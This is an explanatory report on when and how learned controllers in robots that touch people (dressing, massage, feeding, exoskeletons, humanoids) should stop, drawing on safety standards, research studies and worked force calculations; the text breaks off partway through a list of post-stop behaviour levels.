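# Stop conditions for learned controllers in robots that touch human bodies

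## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean for a robot to stop?

Some robots work by touching people. They dress, feed, lift, or massage them, or move a leg through a step. Engineers increasingly train the programs that control these robots on data instead of writing them by hand. A *stop condition* specifies when such a robot must stop or reverse what it is doing, and what it must do then. The required action matters because a robot that stands still can keep pressing or pulling on the person.

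A robot arm might be holding a cardigan at the shoulder opening and drawing the sleeve up over a person's hand and forearm when the person lowers their arm and the fabric catches beneath the elbow. If the person wants it to end, the robot could halt where it is, which leaves the fabric taut, or it could cut the power to its motors, open its gripper, or go back down the person's arm. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, recorded this kind of snag in a study with 12 participants and 264 dressing trials. Their method covered 85% of the arm's length on average, but only 60% when participants lowered the arm. They suggest two possible reasons: the garment then hid almost all of the arm from the camera, and some participants pulled the sleeve and gripper down with large forces, which the training data may not have represented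 well.

### From sensor reading to motor torque

A *policy* is the part of a control program that maps sensor readings to movements. In a *learned policy*, or learned controller, engineers have fitted that mapping to data or rewards. Hao and colleagues' policy takes in a force reading and a cloud of three-dimensional points from a depth camera, showing the garment, the visible part of the arm and the gripper. About once a second, it outputs six numbers, three for a small shift of the gripper and three for a small rotation.

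The researchers first trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards a numerical reward. The simulated arms kept still, because the simulator could not handle cloth on a moving limb reliably. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) describes the still arm as the common assumption of nearly all earlier work on robot dressing. Hao and colleagues then ran the policy on eight people who moved their arms, collected 192 trials, and retrained it on the recordings. The reward for this retraining combined progress up the arm with a penalty for force:

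r_force = −min(1, f/8)²

Here f is the force in newtons (one newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams), and the penalty enters the total with a weight of 0.1. A pull of 4 N therefore lowers the reward by 0.025. The penalty stops growing at 8 N, so pulls of 8 N and 30 N both lower the reward by 0.1. Training on such a reward can make a policy gentler on average, but the formula sets no force at which pulling has to end. The researchers set that limit separately, by ending any trial in which the force passed 18 N.

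The policy's six numbers do not turn a motor by themselves. A *low-level controller* underneath converts them into torques at the joints, usually hundreds of times a second or more. Under *position control* it drives the arm to the commanded position with whatever torque the motors can supply. Under *admittance control* it measures the outside force on the arm and calculates a movement in response, so that a tug on the sleeve shifts the gripper. Under *impedance control*, which Hao and colleagues used, it makes the arm behave as though a spring joined the gripper to its target:

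F = K(x_target − x)

In this equation x is the gripper's actual position, x_target is the position the policy has commanded, and K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Most real controllers add a damping term that resists speed. Suppose K is 200 newtons per metre and the caught fabric holds the gripper 5 cm short of its target. The arm then pulls with 10 N. If the policy keeps moving the target towards the shoulder while the sleeve stays caught, the pull grows by 2 N for every centimetre the gap widens and reaches 18 N at 9 cm.

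If the policy is switched off but its last target stays in place, the spring stays stretched and the arm keeps pulling with the same force. The pull fades only when something moves the target back to the gripper's actual position or reduces the stiffness. A designer therefore has to specify whether a stop switches off the policy or ends the pull.

The hardware can also be springy. *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes stiff actuators, which hold their position against outside forces up to the limit of their strength, from compliant ones, which give way. A common compliant design puts a physical spring in series with the motor. The spring softens a collision whatever the software is doing, but its stiffness cannot change during use.

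The *safety functions* sit beside or below both the policy and the low-level controller. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a monitor that compares the measured force with a limit and halts the arm if the force exceeds it, whatever the policy's latest output. ISO 13849-1, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), grades the reliability of these functions in *performance levels* from a to e, with e the strictest. The *Glossary* of the robot maker Universal Robots describes level d as the second highest. This level allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. The company's own arms are certified at level d, with an architecture in which no single fault can disable the safety function.

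A designer works out the level that a safety function needs from the likelihood and severity of the harm it guards against. Whether the function reaches that level depends partly on the expected time before a component fails dangerously and how well self-checks catch faults. A neural network can output a harmful movement while every component is working properly, so meeting the level is weak evidence that a learned policy behaves well. This is a strong reason to place the force limit outside the policy. The 18 N cut-off in the dressing trials is a stop condition, but to use it as a safety function in a product, a manufacturer would have to show that the sensing and switching behind it meet the required level. Hao and colleagues estimated force from the torques at the robot arm's joints, and they list noise in those estimates as a limitation of their system.

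### Frozen policies and online adaptation

A *frozen policy* is a learned policy that does not change while the robot is in use. *Online adaptation* is a change in a controller's parameters during use, for example when an exoskeleton adjusts the timing of its push to suit the wearer's gait.

A frozen policy is easy to confuse with one that adapts online, because both can respond to changing sensor readings. The dressing policy reacts to a moving arm, and its designers call it adaptive, but it was frozen during the evaluation. They had finished retraining it beforehand, so the same sensor readings would have led to the same calculation in the last trial as in the first. Online adaptation changes the calculation itself, so a test from last month may not apply to the current controller.

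This difference has consequences in law and standards. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the EU's new machinery law, lists "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning among the products that an independent body must assess. CEMA, which represents Europe's makers of farm machinery, adds in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the risk assessment of a self-evolving machine must cover its behaviour after it goes on sale. The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to argument. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets it to include models that stopped learning before sale, because their unpredictability comes from the training and remains afterwards. Under that interpretation, most machine-learning components in machinery would face the stricter rules.

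In its guidance on ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO (2019) asks for a new risk assessment when someone alters a robot's software beyond the manufacturer's limits, and assigns the assessment to the party responsible for the alteration. This works well when a technician installs an update, but it is harder to apply when an exoskeleton has altered its own parameters over a week of walking.

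### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

Any stop can be described by what triggers it and what happens to the power. The robot itself triggers a *protective stop* when it reaches a safety limit. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the current edition of ISO 13482, defines this stop as an interruption that allows an "orderly cessation of motion" for safeguarding.

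A person triggers an *emergency stop* through a dedicated device, usually a red button. ABB's manual for one of its industrial arms describes a state that overrides all other robot controls, removes drive power and lasts until someone resets it by hand. Manufacturers intend the button as secondary protection. Doosan Robotics' manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function* classes it as a complement to safeguards, since it works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, which a person with one arm in a sleeve may be unable to do.

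The *stop categories* describe what happens to the power when a robot stops. They come from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The middle column below follows the Universal Robots glossary, and the right-hand column applies each category to the caught sleeve.

| Stop category | Motion and power | With the sleeve caught at the elbow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once; the joints brake as fast as they can and the arm may leave its path | The brakes can lock the arm with the fabric still taut |
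| 1 | The arm slows to a halt along its path, then power goes off | The gripper may travel a little further towards the shoulder before the arm locks |
| 2 | The arm slows to a halt and power stays on, while the safety system checks that it stays put | The arm holds its place, and can still back away on command |

How safe a category 0 stop is depends on the robot's brakes. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for motor drives, defines it as a stop in which the drive produces no more torque and coasts to rest, provided that no outside force acts on it. Gravity and a person's pull are both outside forces, so an arm without brakes would sag onto the person's lap, though it would also yield to a tug. Manufacturers also choose different defaults. ABB's manual gives category 0 for the emergency stop, while Doosan Robotics sets Safe Stop 1, the drive function that corresponds to category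 1.

This vocabulary comes from factory machines. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the latest standard for industrial arms, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops, and it assumes a workplace that admits only working adults. It excludes healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, and robots that lift people. In a factory, a motionless arm is usually harmless, and none of the three kinds of stop includes letting go.

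A stop is meant to bring a robot in contact with a body to a *safe state*, a condition of posture, force and power that leaves the person at acceptable risk. The safe state differs from task to task. ISO's 2019 guidance allows ways of reaching it other than a protective stop, and notes that designers usually work out a process for controlled *disengagement*, which means ending physical contact rather than motion. The importance of that process varies with the robot. ISO 13482 separates assistive robots that are fastened to the user, such as exoskeletons, from those that the user holds, such as powered walking aids. Someone holding a walking aid can end the assistance by letting go, but the wearer of an exoskeleton is still strapped in after it halts. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision of the same standard, introduces a class of low-power wearable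 robots that the user can overpower, which gives at least some wearers a way out that does not depend on the controller.

### Intended contact, and three reasons to stop

Farajtabar and Charbonneau describe the traditional approach to robot safety as preventing unwanted contact, for example with safety zones. When a task requires touch, they say, the usual approach is to keep the robot's forces within a safe range. *Intended contact* is touch that the task requires, as opposed to a collision. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 covers collisions and physical contact during interaction in separate clauses.

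A robot that treated every contact as a fault could not dress anyone, because it would stop when the cuff first brushed the fingers. In the recordings that Hao and colleagues used for retraining, 95% of the forces were at or below 8 N, so some pull on the arm was normal. It is also impossible to tell from the size of a force alone whether something has gone wrong. Ten newtons may be harmless while a sleeve slides along the forearm but unwelcome when it has hooked under the elbow. Hao and colleagues therefore also ended a trial when the robot had made no progress for more than ten consecutive steps. At about a second per step, a snag that stayed below 18 N could last ten seconds before that rule applied.

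Three kinds of stop condition matter most for robots that touch people. Someone may interrupt the robot by pressing a button or telling it to stop. The contact force may reach a limit, which should be based on what a human body can bear. Or the person being touched may withdraw consent by showing in any way that they no longer accept being touched or moved.

The existing vocabulary covers withdrawal of consent least well. ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as touching that the manufacturer permits, which leaves open whether the person being touched still permits it. In the dressing study, participants could tell the researchers that they felt uncomfortable, and the researchers could then end the trial. At home, there may be no researcher present, and the person may signal by moving instead of speaking. Hao and colleagues aimed to make their policy robust to arm movements that interfere with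 dressing, such as reaching to scratch an itch. A person who wants the robot to stop may well pull the arm away in a similar way, so a policy that has learned to continue when someone scratches an itch may also continue when someone wants it to stop.

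## Which robots that touch people use learned controllers today?

Most robots that touch people use machine learning to find the body, plan a path along it or choose when to move. Learned programs that set the force appear mainly in research exoskeletons. Companies often call all of these components AI, but they fail in different ways, which matters for stop conditions. A perception error can put a massage tool on the wrong part of the back, and a timing error can bring a spoon forward while someone is talking. An error in the trajectory, the path of the robot's hand, can hook a sleeve under an elbow. An error in the force can hurt someone even when the robot is in the right place at the right time.

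### Massage robots

Aescape, a New York company founded in 2017, developed a massage table with two force-sensitive Franka robot arms above it. *5 lessons for robotics entrepreneurs from Aescape’s business model pivot* (Oitzman, 2026) describes an unsupervised session in which the client lies face down and selects areas of the body on a tablet.

The original company is insolvent, but the table was still on sale in May 2026. A new company, Aescape Recovery Inc, bought the assets at a foreclosure sale on 30 January (Leisure Opportunities, *Robot massage company, Aescape Inc, goes bust with shortfall of $157 million*). The new company reports more than 130 deployments and roughly 12,000 sessions a month, which is about three a day per deployment (Ostertag, 2026, *New Aescape CEO Says Company Will Continue Under Revamped Business Model*). Gyms and hotels now buy the table outright and pay for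 a compulsory service that includes remote diagnostics and software updates, so the software may change after the table is installed.

At the start of each massage session, overhead depth sensors record more than a million points on the client's body, and software builds a 3D model from them, according to *AI and Robotic Massage, Delivered On-Demand*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. To design the strokes, the company put sensors on therapists' hands and recorded how the hands moved and how hard they pressed.

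Aescape's patent application, *Method and System for Generating Therapeutic Massage Plan* (2022), describes how a massage recorded on one person could be replayed on another. While a therapist performs a stroke, the system records the tool's position and the force it applies. Software fits a body model to the person on the table, expresses the stroke relative to that model, and converts it to a neutral body for storage. For a new client, the software fits a model to the client's body and converts the stored stroke to match. The controller then follows a series of positions and target forces. In one version of the design, the therapist's recording sets the maximum intensity, and the client's preferences can only reduce it.

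A replayed recording is not a learned policy, because nobody has fitted a mapping from sensor readings to movements. The patent application also describes a learned version, in which software fits a model to a group of similar strokes and uses it to generate new motions and forces. Patent applications cover many possible designs, so this one is weak evidence of which design the tables in gyms use.

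Aescape's marketing does not establish whether its robot uses a learned controller. In *Behind the Magic of Movement*, the company contrasts its motion planner with systems that use pre-programmed motions, and says that the planner learns from every session. A picture caption in Oitzman's article calls the treatments "preprogrammed". These descriptions could both be accurate if therapists fix the sequence of strokes and the planner joins them smoothly. The benefits Aescape lists, such as smoother transitions and a quick response to changes in pressure, do not require a learned controller.

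ASME reports that clients' preferred pressure, duration and target areas feed into a collective model that personalises later massages. The company may retrain the model between sessions and send it out in an update. The report does not show that the force controller adapts during a massage. An arm that presses less when the client taps a button is following a new setting, and one that gives way over a shoulder blade is using ordinary force feedback.

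The client can interrupt the robot in two ways. Aescape's *Massage Reimagined* lists a pause function, which halts the session temporarily, and an emergency stop button, which ends it. The company's founder told Mikhail (2024, *I tried this company’s 30-minute AI-powered robotic massage*) that a large red button in the middle of the screen stops the massage and makes the arms move away. Unless a spring or counterweight lifts the arms off the client's back, this disengagement needs motor power, so the button cannot cut all power at once.

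The patent application also covers what the robot could do when it gets stuck. The software compares the tool's actual position with its intended one and registers a fault when the gap passes a threshold. In one version the threshold rises with the downward force, so a tool that presses harder can lag further behind before the software reacts. The robot first changes the size or direction of the force. If that fails, it can slow down, stop advancing, lift off the body or abort the massage.

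One of the early responses is to push harder along the skin to overcome friction. That makes sense if the fabric is sticking, but a client who tenses up or shifts under the tool could produce a similar gap. The design is meant to complete as much of the massage as possible and treats resistance mainly as an obstacle. To use resistance as a stop signal, a designer would have to put lifting the tool off the body much earlier in the sequence.

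EMMA, a robot from the Singapore company AiTreat, gives massages based on traditional Chinese medicine. Its sensors measure the stiffness of muscles and tendons, and the company says that AI calculates a suitable massage from the readings. That description could fit a learned choice of treatment, a learned force controller or neither. KrASIA, a business news site, reported in an undated article that the company launched EMMA commercially in 2017 and that there were 13 robots in eight clinics. Robotics and Automation News (2023) reported an evaluation at the Mayo Clinic in the United States and plans for a randomised trial in Singapore on lower back pain. AI Ecosystem's profile *AITREAT Companies* lists two newer models, EMMA 7 and EMMA 7 Pro, but it is undated, so it is poor evidence that the company was still selling them in 2026.

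*Autonomous path planning and stabilizing force interaction control for robotic massage*, a 2024 paper, describes a research prototype that uses deep learning to identify the back and its acupuncture points in camera images. Separate programs plan the path and adjust the force as the tissue changes from soft to hard. If the neural network made a mistake, the tool would go to the wrong place, but the force controller would still regulate how hard it pressed.

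Researchers in Munich and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) want robots to learn how therapists touch patients. MIT's *Personalized Physical Therapy* describes a clinical study in which therapists wear force-sensing gloves while they treat patients. The researchers are using the recordings to train a generative model of how each therapist handles a patient. First experiments with a robot showed that the approach is feasible, and the next step is a long-term clinical study.

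### Exoskeletons

A powered exoskeleton applies torque to a joint through straps or cuffs. For decades, engineers programmed the timing of that torque by hand for particular activities, such as walking at a steady speed. In two 2024 *Nature* papers, neural networks replaced much of that work.

Molinaro and colleagues, in *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, trained a network to estimate the *joint moment*, the turning force that the wearer's own muscles produce around the hip and knee. The exoskeleton then assisted the wearer by applying a scaled-down version of the estimate. Across 28 activities, from walking to sudden sideways cuts, the network's estimates had an average R² of 0.83 against laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. In ten activities, the assistance reduced the wearer's effort by 5.3% to 19.7% compared with wearing the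 device while it applied no torque.

Suppose the muscles produce 60 newton-metres at the hip and the exoskeleton adds a fifth of that, or 12. If the network wrongly estimates 90 newton-metres, the motor applies 18. The low-level controller makes the motor deliver the commanded torque accurately even when the estimate is wrong, so the error reaches the body.

Luo and colleagues, in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, trained their controller by reinforcement learning on a simulated body wearing a simulated exoskeleton, then moved it to a real hip exoskeleton without first collecting data from human wearers. The controller reduced the energy people used by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in climbing stairs. The method avoids long calibration sessions with each wearer. A controller trained this way can finish all its training before its first physical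 contact with a person, so the quality of the simulated body matters a great deal.

Both controllers respond to the wearer from moment to moment, but they are frozen policies.

An exoskeleton can also leave the main decision to its wearer. *Tongue-Controlled Hand Exoskeleton Achieves 96% Grasping Success* (Nandi, 2026) describes a device for people with spinal cord injuries that combines a soft robotic hand with electrical stimulation. The wearer controls it with the tongue. People who most need such a device may be unable to press a button, so they may have to stop a grasp with the same control they use to start it.

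### Arms that feed, dress and wash

The commercial feeding robot Obi moves along manually programmed paths. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) keeps those paths and adds a learned model that determines when the robot should advance. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which together pick up head movements, chewing and speech. A small neural network uses each second of data to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite.

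A single comparison turns the prediction into a command:

proceed if ŷ ≤ τ, and stop if ŷ > τ

Here ŷ is the predicted time to the next bite and τ is a threshold that the user can choose. If the network predicts five seconds, the robot advances when τ is six seconds and waits when τ is four. The researchers present the choice to users as an assertiveness scale from 1 to 5.

Padmanabha and colleagues trained the network on data from 14 people without motor impairments. Its predictions were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for a method that always guessed the mean. With the threshold fixed at six seconds, its stop and proceed commands matched the recorded ones 66.8% of the time. A robot that always advanced would have matched 39.6%, which implies that one that never moved would have matched about 60%. The network's advantage on this measure is therefore small, although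 a robot that never moved could not be used for feeding. The researchers caution that the measure does not show whether a bite came at a good moment, since people accept many different timings.

Despite these numbers, all 15 participants in the next study, none of whom had motor impairments, found the timing appropriate when they ate alone, and 13 did when they ate in conversation. One of the other two felt that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". The researchers then tried the system on a different robot arm at home with two people who had motor impairments. One chose the least assertive setting and the other chose the most assertive.

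The learned stop in this system pauses the spoon where it is until the prediction falls below the threshold. In the first user study, people sometimes opened their mouths in anticipation, and the movement halted the robot just before it arrived. For the home trials, the researchers made the robot complete its approach once it was within 5 cm of the mouth, whatever the network predicted. This fixed the annoying pauses, but turning the head or starting to speak also no longer stops the robot in those last 5 cm, where the user has to rely on the feeding system's other safety features.

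Older ways of timing a bite give the user less chance to change their mind. With the common open-mouth trigger, the robot completes its approach after detecting an open mouth once. WAFFLE keeps checking for most of the approach, so a person who starts to chew or talk can still make the robot wait.

Dressing robots use learned controllers to plan the gripper's path. *Dressing in Motion* uses a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a short series of gripper positions and orientations remains. The researchers trained the version for real people on 210 demonstrations in which an operator steered the robot by hand and the person being dressed kept still. A separate geometric calculation, which is not learned, compares successive camera views of the uncovered arm. It shifts the planned positions to follow the arm and limits each shift to prevent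 sudden movements.

In tests with nine participants, the sleeve covered 88% of the arm on average. Coverage fell to 50% when participants reached out to receive an object. The policy is frozen, and the path adapts only by following the arm.

This policy has no force input, so it can detect a caught sleeve only if the snag is visible to the camera, which the garment often blocks. The researchers limited the tool force to 120 N and the momentum of the moving arm to 20 kg·m/s. They also ended a trial if the garment touched the body in an unacceptable way or the robot stalled for more than five seconds. Hao and colleagues used a cut-off of 18 N in their dressing trials. The two experiments measured force on different systems, but the gap is large enough to show that researchers have no common force limit for stopping a dressing robot.

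Robots that wash people have stayed closer to conventional control. *RABBIT* (Madan et al., 2024) describes a robot that uses colour and thermal images to distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin. The robot washes, rinses and dries the skin with movements that the researchers designed by hand, while a soft tool and a compliant controller keep the contact gentle. The user study had 12 participants, including one with severe mobility limitations.

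*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach that combines learned and hand-written skills in one robot. A *safety filter*, which is a separate program, changes or blocks movement commands that would break a limit. Fixed rules prevent collisions, and a large language model adds preferences, such as not blocking someone's view of the television. The researchers tested the system on four daily activities in simulated homes and two caregiving tasks with real users. The rules can refer to distance, region, orientation and velocity, but not to contact force. One example rule requires the robot to stay at least 10 cm away from people while it holds a knife. A washing robot could not follow such a rule, because its sponge has to touch the skin.

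### Care robots and humanoids

Lifting or turning a person is harder to automate because the robot carries part of the body's weight. Japan's best-known project is AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo. Reuters reported in February 2025 that AIREC had rolled a man onto his side, which carers do to change an incontinence pad or prevent bedsores. The project's leader, Shigeki Sugano, did not expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030.

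Other work on humanoids involves lighter contact. *Humanoid Robot Touch May Influence Mood and Emotional Expression* (Nandi, 2026) reports a preliminary study of how a humanoid's touch relates to changes in mood, with possible uses in therapy. Even a light touch needs a stop condition, because a person may find it unwelcome at any force.

General-purpose robots may eventually take on physical care as well. Many now use *vision-language-action models*, large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Wu and colleagues note that robots using these models have cleaned kitchens and folded laundry, but that most of the training data comes from places with no people present, and that the people who most need physical help are the least represented in robot datasets. These robots have therefore had little practice at tasks such as putting a shirt on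 someone with a stiff shoulder.

### Which learned parts command force?

The table below compares the systems by what their learned part does and what sets the force on the person.

| System | What is learned | What sets the force on the body | Does the controller change in use? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aescape | Body analysis and preferences, by the company's account | A force controller with target forces | Updates and preference learning; no clear evidence of change during a massage | On sale in May 2026 |
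| EMMA | Choice of massage, by the company's account | Unclear | Unclear | Sold since 2017; 2026 status uncertain |
| Exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues | Estimate of joint moments | The estimate, scaled down | No; frozen network | Laboratory |
| Exoskeleton of Luo and colleagues | Assistance at the hip | The learned controller | No; frozen after simulation | Laboratory |
| WAFFLE | Timing of bites | The feeding robot's own controller | No; the user can change a threshold | Laboratory and two homes |
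| *Dressing in Motion* | Path of the gripper | The arm's motion controller and the garment | No; the path follows the arm | Laboratory |
| Dressing policy of Hao and colleagues | Small shifts of the gripper, using force readings | An impedance controller | No; frozen during evaluation | Laboratory |

In two of these seven systems, both laboratory exoskeletons, the learned output determines the torque on the body. In the two dressing systems it sets the robot's path, and in WAFFLE it determines when the robot advances along a path. Aescape's learned parts seem to shape a massage that a conventional force controller delivers. The public descriptions of EMMA are too vague to classify it.

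A learned controller that only chooses the robot's path can still cause a dangerous force, as in the example of the caught sleeve, but a conventional controller carries out the motion, and engineers can measure and limit the force there.

A torque limit on an exoskeleton is also useful, but it misses more of the dangers. A torque of ten newton-metres at the hip may help the leg swing forward at one point in a step and throw the wearer off balance half a second later. Both pushes would be within the limit, so the stop condition for a learned exoskeleton controller has to depend on the timing of the torque as well as its size.

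## When is stopping itself dangerous?

A stop is dangerous when it removes a force the person depends on or leaves a harmful force in place. When a robot is lifting someone out of bed, its motors are holding that person up. If the robot's arm has pinned someone's leg against a bed rail, the arm has to move to release it. The right response to a stop command therefore depends on the task, and the robot usually needs power to carry out that response.

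### A halted arm can keep pressing

Suppose an arm pressing on a person's thigh behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. Its target lies inside the body, 5 cm beyond the point where the flesh has stopped the tool. The arm presses with

F = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 N

which is roughly the weight of 5 kg. After a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, the arm goes on pressing with 50 N for as long as the software leaves the target where it was. The safety system checks only that the arm stays put, so it detects nothing wrong.

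A force monitor could miss the problem too. In *Towards Physical Human-Robot Interaction using Force Support for Nursing Care Bed Activities*, Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues list contact limits for 13 body regions, derived from a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. The lowest is 65 N, for the face. These limits are for collisions, but the researchers use them because they know of no values for force that a robot applies on purpose. A force of 50 N, below all of these limits, may be pleasant for a few seconds of massage, but half an hour of it could injure the shin of someone with poor circulation.

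Cutting the power may not free the leg. If brakes lock the joints, the flesh stays compressed, at first with about the same 50 N of force, until a helper releases the brakes or pulls the person out.

Resetting the target to the tool's actual position, which would ease the pull on a caught sleeve, still leaves some pressure here. Suppose the flesh also behaves like a spring, with a stiffness of 2,500 N/m, so that 50 N has dented it by 2 cm. Once the software resets the target, the flesh pushes the tool outwards by a distance y until the two springs balance:

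1,000 × y = 2,500 × (0.02 − y)

The tool moves back 1.4 cm and still presses with 14 N. To remove the force, the controller has to move the target back the full 2 cm, to where the skin was before contact, and then slightly further to end the contact. Real flesh is less predictable. Kowalski and colleagues describe soft tissue as layered and viscoelastic, so its resistance depends on how fast and how long something presses on it. They also expect its properties to vary with body composition and muscle contraction. A designer therefore cannot fix the release distance in advance, and the robot has to measure the force as it backs off.

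### Hold, go limp, retreat or lower

After a stop command, an arm can hold its position, retreat along the path it took, slowly lower whatever it is carrying, or go limp. If it goes limp with the power off and no brakes, it drops under its own weight. It can also go limp under *gravity compensation*, in which the motors support only the arm's weight, so a person can push it aside with little effort. This requires power and a working controller.

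The table shows the hazard that each response can leave behind. These hazards follow from the mechanics of the tasks, not from accident reports.

| Situation when the stop comes | Hold | Go limp | Retreat along the path | Lower slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm clamping a limb against a surface | Pressure continues | An unpowered arm rests its weight on the limb | Tool drags on the skin or hits someone who has moved | Pressure rises if the limb is underneath |
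| Person half lifted | Pressure builds where the robot supports the body | Person drops | Person comes down where the bed or chair used to be | Person lands on an edge or a carer's hand |
| Exoskeleton in mid-stride | Wearer topples over the standing leg | Weak or paralysed legs buckle | Leg swings back while the body moves forward | Wearer sinks with nothing to sit on |
| Utensil in the mouth | Teeth or palate strike a rigid object if the head moves | Utensil tips onto the tongue | Utensil pulls on the teeth if the person has bitten down | Utensil presses on the tongue and lower teeth |
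| Sleeve caught on an elbow | Fabric stays taut | An unpowered arm hangs from the sleeve | Gripper runs into an arm that has moved | Sleeve drags the arm down |
| Humanoid balancing on two legs | Locked joints let it topple | It collapses | It steps into someone behind it | It crouches onto a person below |

When a limb is clamped, the best response is usually to reduce the force and then retreat slowly, as Aescape's massage arms do when a client presses the stop button. The retreat needs its own limits on speed, force and distance. If the force rises during the retreat, the robot should stop and switch to gravity compensation so that the person or a helper can move the robot's arm.

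When a sleeve catches, the robot should first slacken the fabric. The gripper can then move back towards the person's hand, but it should follow the current position of the person's arm, because the recorded path may now run through their elbow. The robot can also open its gripper, which stops the pull immediately even if the robot's arm cannot move. This leaves the person with one arm in the garment, which is inconvenient but seldom causes injury.

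When a robot stops with a utensil in someone's mouth, the danger depends largely on the arm's stiffness. If an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m holds a spoon still and the person coughs, moving their head 2 cm, the spoon pushes on the teeth or palate with 20 N. At 100 N/m, it pushes with 2 N. A sensible stop procedure would reduce the arm's stiffness while still supporting the spoon's weight, wait for the person to release the spoon if they have bitten on it, and then withdraw it along the path it took in.

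Stopping can be dangerous when a robot has partly lifted someone, because the person still needs to reach a surface that can take their weight. If their hips are 30 cm above the mattress and the robot goes limp, they could land at up to 2.4 metres per second. Lowering them at 5 cm per second takes six seconds, which would look like a failed stop to anyone testing for a quick halt. The robot must also be able to finish the movement after a fault. A recall notice reproduced by RecallCheck concerns a training device with a rope that supports part of the patient's body weight. If the motor controller failed, the rope could move up or down uncontrollably. A designer could add a mechanical damper that slows the descent whatever the motor controller does.

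Even an arm with a low payload rating can move a person into this dangerous position. Kowalski and colleagues used an arm rated to carry 7 kg to push an 80 kg dummy sideways across a care bed, and it moved the dummy about 10 cm in all eight attempts.

The dummy was also a poor substitute for a person. The average force was 1.28 times that for a man or woman of almost the same weight when a carer rolled it towards herself, and 2.74 times when she rolled it away. A dummy that is harder to roll may also stay on its side when a person would roll back, so a stop test using it could make it look safer than it is for the robot to go limp.

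### An exoskeleton halted in mid-stride

With each step, a walking person's body moves forward over one foot. An exoskeleton that freezes at that point can trip its wearer, and one that loses power can let them collapse.

Exoskeleton manufacturers have chosen different responses to a loss of power. *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons* (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017) compares three devices using documents submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. When the ReWalk loses power, the wearer's weight turns the motors, which slow the descent into a collapsed sitting position. The Indego and the Ekso lock the knees and free the hips, which is meant to let the wearer stay standing. He, Eguren and colleagues thought it was still unclear how well the devices' strategies for dealing with falls worked.

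Each response suits some parts of a step better than others. A locked knee can support someone whose leg is straight beneath them. If the knee locks while the leg is swinging forward, it stays bent, and the wearer has to balance on the other leg and crutches. Sinking slowly avoids a sudden fall, but the wearer ends up near the floor and probably needs help getting up. All three devices required a trained companion or therapist to be present.

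When a foot hits an obstacle, the motor torque in that leg of the ReWalk rises. Once the torque passes a threshold, the device alerts the wearer with a buzzer and vibration and moves the leg back to a standing position. This is a good example of a stop condition written for the task, since it specifies a trigger and a posture in which the wearer has both feet under them.

The safe state also depends on who is wearing the device. The learned exoskeleton controllers published in *Nature* in 2024 assisted people who could walk unaided. If the motors stopped helping, these wearers could keep walking on their own, although a sudden loss of torque might still make them stumble. For someone with paralysed legs, zero torque from the same controller could cause a fall. A manufacturer that adapts a learned controller for a new group of patients therefore has to reconsider its stop behaviour, even if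 the policy stays the same.

Some exoskeletons also balance for the wearer. Wandercraft's Atalante X lets patients exercise hands-free in rehabilitation centres. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) records that the device could lose its balance sideways and cause the patient to fall. The recall covered three units in the United States, and the FDA attributed the problem to use error. Until Wandercraft could provide further instructions, a certified operator had to keep at least one hand on the device's handles throughout each session, in effect acting as a backup for the balance controller.

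### Humanoids that fall without power

A walking humanoid has to keep balancing to stay upright, so it falls over when it loses power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the *fail-passive gap*, where "fail-passive" describes a machine that becomes safe when it loses power.

Researchers at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. If a light curtain detected anyone entering, or someone pressed the emergency stop button, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless stop command. The robot then had to come to a balanced standstill and wait for a manual reset.

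Engineers can calculate the reliability of most of this chain. In a comparable Siemens system, the detection part has about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and the decision part has 5 per billion, and both qualify for performance level e. The last part of that system is a pair of switches that cut the power, which a balancing robot cannot use. The G1 instead relies on its balancing policy, which runs on a computer without a safety rating, and Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for that part. A certified button can therefore deliver the stop command very reliably, but the robot may still fail to carry it out.

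Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the response to a category 1 stop, but the motors stay powered while the robot stands, which is closer to category 2. They leave the final classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops and when, if ever, its power goes off.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the work of a study group at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. The group warns that braking a humanoid and cutting its power does not necessarily make it safe, because engineers must assume that a locked pose is unstable. Current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg, and one that slumps to the ground could trap a toddler or an older person underneath.

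As an example of how a future standard might classify robots, the group sorts their behaviour after an emergency stop, fault or power loss into levels:

- Level 0: the robot cuts power to all its components at once.
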